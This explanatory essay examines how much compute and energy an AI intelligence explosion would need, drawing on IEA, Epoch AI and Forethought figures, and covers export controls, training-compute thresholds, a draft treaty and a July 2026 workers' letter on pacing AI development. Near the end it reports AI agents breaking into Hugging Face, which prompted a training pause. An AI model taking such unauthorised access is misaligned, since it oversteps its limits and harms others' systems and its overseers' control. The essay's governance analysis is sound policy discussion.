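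Electricity use could also rise without new buildings. *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber on the November outlook, puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts. Running all of it continuously would take about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year, roughly twice what data centres used in 2025. Much of the gap isn't available for AI, because operators keep some capacity in reserve and fill new buildings with servers gradually. But a fixed stock of chips only limits how much power companies can draw, and they may not be drawing that much yet.

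Even at 1,000 terawatt-hours, data centres would account for only about 3% of the world's electricity. The difficulty is that they need so much of it in one place. Sandberg discusses a proposal by Eric Chaisson that complex systems use more and more power per kilogram, and notes that a small system of this kind needn't use much energy in total. The IEA likewise reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027, a rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

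### How fast supply could follow

Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can currently support, although companies are unlikely to build them all, according to the outlook. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for grid connections worldwide. That figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it doesn't measure unmet demand. The agency thinks better equipment and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect fairly soon, which suggests part of the delay is administrative.

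Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from gas. The IEA estimates that such a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because a data centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second and the generators have to be reliable. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and turbines are now scarce, so generating power on site may not be any quicker.

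Chip production faces shortages too. The fast memory that AI chips need became scarce in late 2025 or early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, as bottlenecks alongside turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, with a timescale of two to six years.

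The table compares how long it takes to improve software with how long it takes to add hardware. The software figures come from Forethought and the rest from Epoch AI.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune an existing model | days to months |
| Train a new leading model | about 3 months |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 years |
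| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A fast software explosion could be over before new hardware arrived. In the earlier calculation with r at 1.2 and an eightfold initial speed-up, the software doublings last 11 months in total. A typical data centre ordered on the first day would open after the last doubling. In a slower version lasting 2.3 years, new data centres would open before the end, but a new chip factory still wouldn't be ready. If r is below 1, progress stays fast only while the stock of chips grows, so construction delays would limit the whole process.

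However, hardware that companies have already ordered would keep arriving. The IEA tracks 93 data centres built for AI, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that they should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. An intelligence explosion that began during this construction would coincide with a large rise in power draw that it hadn't caused.

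Epoch AI expects supply to respond more slowly as projects get bigger. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost so much that investors prefer to grow in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next. Larger steps also take longer, by about a year for each tenfold increase. At the 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

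The extra year is uncertain. The same article later puts the increase at eight months and says it could be four. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years, and a government could pay for faster construction. AI and robots might also speed up design and construction, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. The predicted slowdown hadn't appeared in OpenAI's budget in 2026 either. The company committed to tripling its spending on compute, while its stock of compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year.

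### What slower growth in compute would do

The length of training runs also limits how much compute each one can use. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth doing. Companies will probably reach that length around 2027. After that, training compute will grow more slowly unless companies add chips faster, which would increase power demand.

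Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. Becker works at METR, and they measure progress by METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and companies discover better algorithms by running experiments. With their estimates, this gives

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experiment compute)

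Growth rates here are measured on a log scale. If both kinds of compute rise tenfold, the time horizon rises by a factor of 10^0.885, or about 7.7. If compute grows at half its usual rate, the time horizon also grows at half its usual rate.

One test of part of the model used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used largely the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude, though they levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

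They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI systems that can do month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that can do them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer. For example, systems that can do week-long tasks half the time arrive seven years late instead of two.

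This is useful as an estimate of what happens without a software explosion. It can't show whether one is possible, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, because experiment compute is the model's only input to research, so adding AI researchers doesn't speed up research. When they add human staff to the model, halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, but they don't count AI systems as staff.

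The model also assumes that the time horizon grows at a constant rate of about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which seems too little to explain the acceleration. New methods such as reinforcement learning on reasoning probably explain much of the difference, so progress may depend less on compute than the model implies.

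### From chip design to industry

AI could eventually help to remove the hardware limits. Forethought describes three feedback loops that would probably start one after another and then run together:

| Loop | What AI takes over | Chance of acceleration, with earlier loops running | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 50% | about 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | about 75% | about 10⁶-fold |
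| Chip production | mining, transport, building and running chip factories | about 90% | about 10⁵-fold on Earth's energy |

The chances are rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table because each new loop adds to the ones before it. So a software loop too weak to accelerate on its own could still be part of an explosion that includes better chips.

Chip design would probably come second because it is harder to automate. Much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice, and many experiments have to be done in the physical world. A factory can sometimes start making a new chip design immediately, but a new kind of manufacturing machine has to be built and installed first. Still, the returns to hardware research have been high, with each doubling of research historically producing roughly five doublings in computation per dollar.

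Whether this loop uses more electricity depends on computation per joule:

power draw = computation per second ÷ computation per joule

If companies replaced their chips with ones that did ten times as much work per joule, a data centre could do ten times as much computation on the same power supply. So an explosion driven by better software and better chips wouldn't need more power, as long as efficiency grew as fast as computation. Forethought expects about a hundredfold improvement in chip technology within the present approach, close to the 200-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for energy efficiency. The rest of the millionfold would require hardware near the Landauer limit. Power draw would probably rise well before hardware became that efficient, because companies have little reason to switch off old chips while their work is worth more than the electricity they use.

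Energy use has to rise once computation grows faster than its energy efficiency. In Forethought's sequence, that happens at the latest when robots are building chip factories and multiplying the number of chips, and energy then sets the limit. A 100,000-fold expansion of the 17 gigawatts of AI data centres that the IEA tracks would, at the same efficiency, draw 1,700 terawatts, which is around 85 times humanity's present power use and about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Forethought thinks a further 10⁹-fold increase would be possible by capturing the Sun's entire output from space.

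The speed of such an expansion is much harder to judge. Forethought suggests that chip production might eventually double within days, because a fruit fly population, and so its number of brains, can double that quickly. But fruit flies live on energy that plants have already captured. An industry that doubled every few days would soon use up stored fuel and have to build its own energy supply at the same pace.

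Suppose a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy needed to make and install it. If the industry used all the output of its panels to make more panels, their number would double about every eight months (ln 2 × 1 year), with nothing left to run the chips. Doubling every five days would require panels that generated the energy needed to make and install them in about a week. Better technology could shorten the time required, but software isn't subject to this limit.

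Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible, and their energy use would differ a great deal. In the gradual scenario, better software and chip design aren't enough to accelerate progress, so the explosion starts slowly as industry expands, and energy use grows throughout. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and power use could stay flat for a while before years of construction. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI systems know how to build factories and power stations much faster. Existing electricity supplies would be enough for the software improvements, but the industrial growth that followed would need new supplies almost immediately.

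For industry as a whole, the IEA projects a much smaller effect, estimating that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. The increase would be small mostly because the growth would be in knowledge-based services in rich countries, where extra output takes relatively little energy. Known uses of AI could also save more than 13 exajoules a year by then, about 3% of the energy that final users consume, if companies and governments removed the barriers to adopting them. These estimates are reasonable if AI mainly helps with office work, but they would be far too low if robots were building mines, factories and power stations to make more robots.

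## Who could start a rapid rise, and what limits on computing power would do

The compute an intelligence explosion needs also decides who could start one, and whether anyone else would notice.

If Byrnes is right about a brain-like method, almost any good research group could start a rapid rise once it had the idea. His ten H100s would draw about 14 kilowatts for a couple of weeks, as much as a dozen American homes. Nobody could detect the work from its power use, and a cap on chips or electricity wouldn't prevent it unless the cap also restricted ordinary computing. A cap could still limit what came next, because a million copies of the finished system would draw 450 megawatts.

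If every advance needs a larger training run, only a few companies and states could pay for an intelligence explosion, their sites would be hard to hide, and a cap on chips or power would slow progress directly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the leading chips. More countries would also have influence, as Forethought expects that an explosion that needed better chips would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. One that needed a large industrial expansion might favour China and the Gulf states, which can build quickly.

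A software explosion would start wherever the most chips already are. Forethought thinks this would most likely be in the United States, and that a single company could end up with most of the power if it pulled far enough ahead. Outsiders could easily see the data centre but not the explosion happening inside it, because running AI researchers uses about as much electricity as serving customers.

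A freeze on new chips would slow this kind of explosion only if r, the returns to software research, were below 1, but removing existing chips would slow it at any value of r. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, the whole series of doublings took 2.3 years at 1 gigawatt. With half the chips, each doubling would take twice as long, so the series would take 4.6 years and use the same 20 terawatt-hours. Governments would gain time, but progress would still accelerate. They would gain less time if AI researchers duplicate one another's work, because losing half of them would then slow progress by less than half.

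### How long a lead lasts

Better software reduces the compute everyone else needs, if it spreads. A rough measure of how fast it spreads now is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

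Four months is probably too short, and half a year or a little more seems a fair estimate. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show.

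Even so, that lead is short. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year or less. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett gives figures of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model and only a few for running it. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, limits on training can no longer restrict who uses it.

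The present lag is good evidence that methods spread, but it is weak evidence that rivals could keep up during an explosion, when the lag might be very different. If the leading company's research became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. Rivals also learn from what the leaders publish and sell, and a company in the middle of an explosion might release nothing.

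### What export controls slowed

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. If large training runs were essential, Chinese models should have fallen well behind. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 |
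| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May 2025 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148 |

The Chinese models were trained with much less compute. Effective controls would have that effect, but so would a shortage of money, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took only 4.9×10²⁴ FLOP without facing any controls. In the six months between its two models in the table, DeepSeek gained about 4 points with almost no increase in training compute. That is around 60% of the frontier's pace, although each score is uncertain by several points. The models kept improving even though the controls may have kept training runs small.

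Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation researchers used to invent 36 methods that went into the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the computation used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it. A quarter of the methods needed almost no computation, because they were more efficient ways to do the same arithmetic. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough chips for it.

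His count leaves out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. The computation used to develop new methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that continued, developing the typical method in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps on computing power would then have more effect than they would have had in the past.

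Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress more than this, by making it harder to find and test the methods that work best at scale. He credits such methods with perhaps 99% of past gains. But the transformer, the most important of them, took only 4×10¹⁹ FLOP and a machine with eight chips to develop, by Barnett's estimate. At the efficiency of an H100, that much computation uses 38 kilowatt-hours. A cap on computing power would hardly have prevented the invention of the transformer, but it would have prevented most of the benefit, which came from training large transformers. Both views can therefore be right, because controls on chips can greatly limit the use of discoveries while doing little to stop them from being made.

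### Thresholds for training compute

Many proposals would regulate training runs above a certain number of FLOP. The basic reason, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that compute is a key input to frontier models and makes up a large part of their developers' costs. Regulators can also count FLOP in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments prevent training runs above a critical size by controlling either access to large computing sites or the hardware itself.

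Josephson objects that software progress keeps changing where a compute limit would need to be set. Large gains may come from runs below the threshold, and a training threshold doesn't count the extra computation a model uses when it reasons at length. The table supports his objection. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped GPT-4 in 2023 but allowed Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher with just over a quarter of the compute.

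*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for an international body with exclusive rights to develop the most advanced AI, conceded that cheaper models might make a compute threshold unworkable, and called for flexible rules. Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep pace with better software. If software improves threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 4×10²⁴ after three years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it would have to fall to 10²³, and the rules would apply to many more companies and universities.

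One argument for thresholds is that limiting the largest training runs might also slow progress in smaller models, which often learn from larger ones. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

### Limits on research as well

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team would restrict research too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty might last for decades, until researchers had learned how to make superintelligence safe. The energy figures below assume the efficiency of H100 chips.

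| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed | under 10 MWh |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | approval and monitoring | 10 MWh to 1 GWh |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned | over 1 GWh |

DeepSeek-V3.2 would have been about four times over the limit and Grok 4 about 500 times. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed in the worked case, that many would take five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

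Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well. If software improves threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks at the same rate, from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of progress. Finally, a different kind of AI might need far less compute than deep learning, so limits on training runs would miss it. Byrnes's predicted run of 2×10²² FLOP, for instance, is a fiftieth the size of the runs the draft would ban.

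The draft therefore tries to cover all three views of what an explosion needs, but doing so has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that the world would forgo useful AI, and that a government could abuse the powers it gained. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, partly because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist.

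Even with the political will, research would be harder to check than chips. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what people are working on. Monitoring would be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that rules for human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Limits on research would therefore be weakest during an intelligence explosion, so they would have to prevent one from starting.

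In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli suggests a narrower approach: a government that wants to slow AI could limit efficiency gains before gains in capability. In his model, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6%, from his baseline of 1.07 to 1, would rule out an explosion however capable AI became. The 6% shouldn't be taken literally, since at the top of his range for the returns, they would have to fall by 60%. Limiting efficiency would also block improvements that make AI cheaper and less energy-intensive, which companies and their customers would be very reluctant to give up.

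### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, most of them at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask for a slowdown now or specify whether the tools should limit chips, power or research.

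Their reason is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that can't slow down alone without falling behind. Scher and colleagues make the same point about countries, estimating that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A company can stop briefly, as OpenAI did when it paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A longer pause would need an agreement, and one OpenAI signatory warned that coordination between companies raises antitrust problems.

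Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that it drew criticism from both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter plays down the danger, and doubts that security measures or oversight could contain a superintelligence that improves itself. Others see any groundwork for international control as a step towards tyranny.

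A more practical objection is that limits could come too late. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on the laboratories to set up a shared pacing framework immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Barnett's analysis supports their urgency, since he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and the spread of chips difficult to reverse. If an explosion on existing chips took only 11 months, as in one of the earlier calculations, governments that waited for clear signs of it would have less than a year to negotiate and impose limits.
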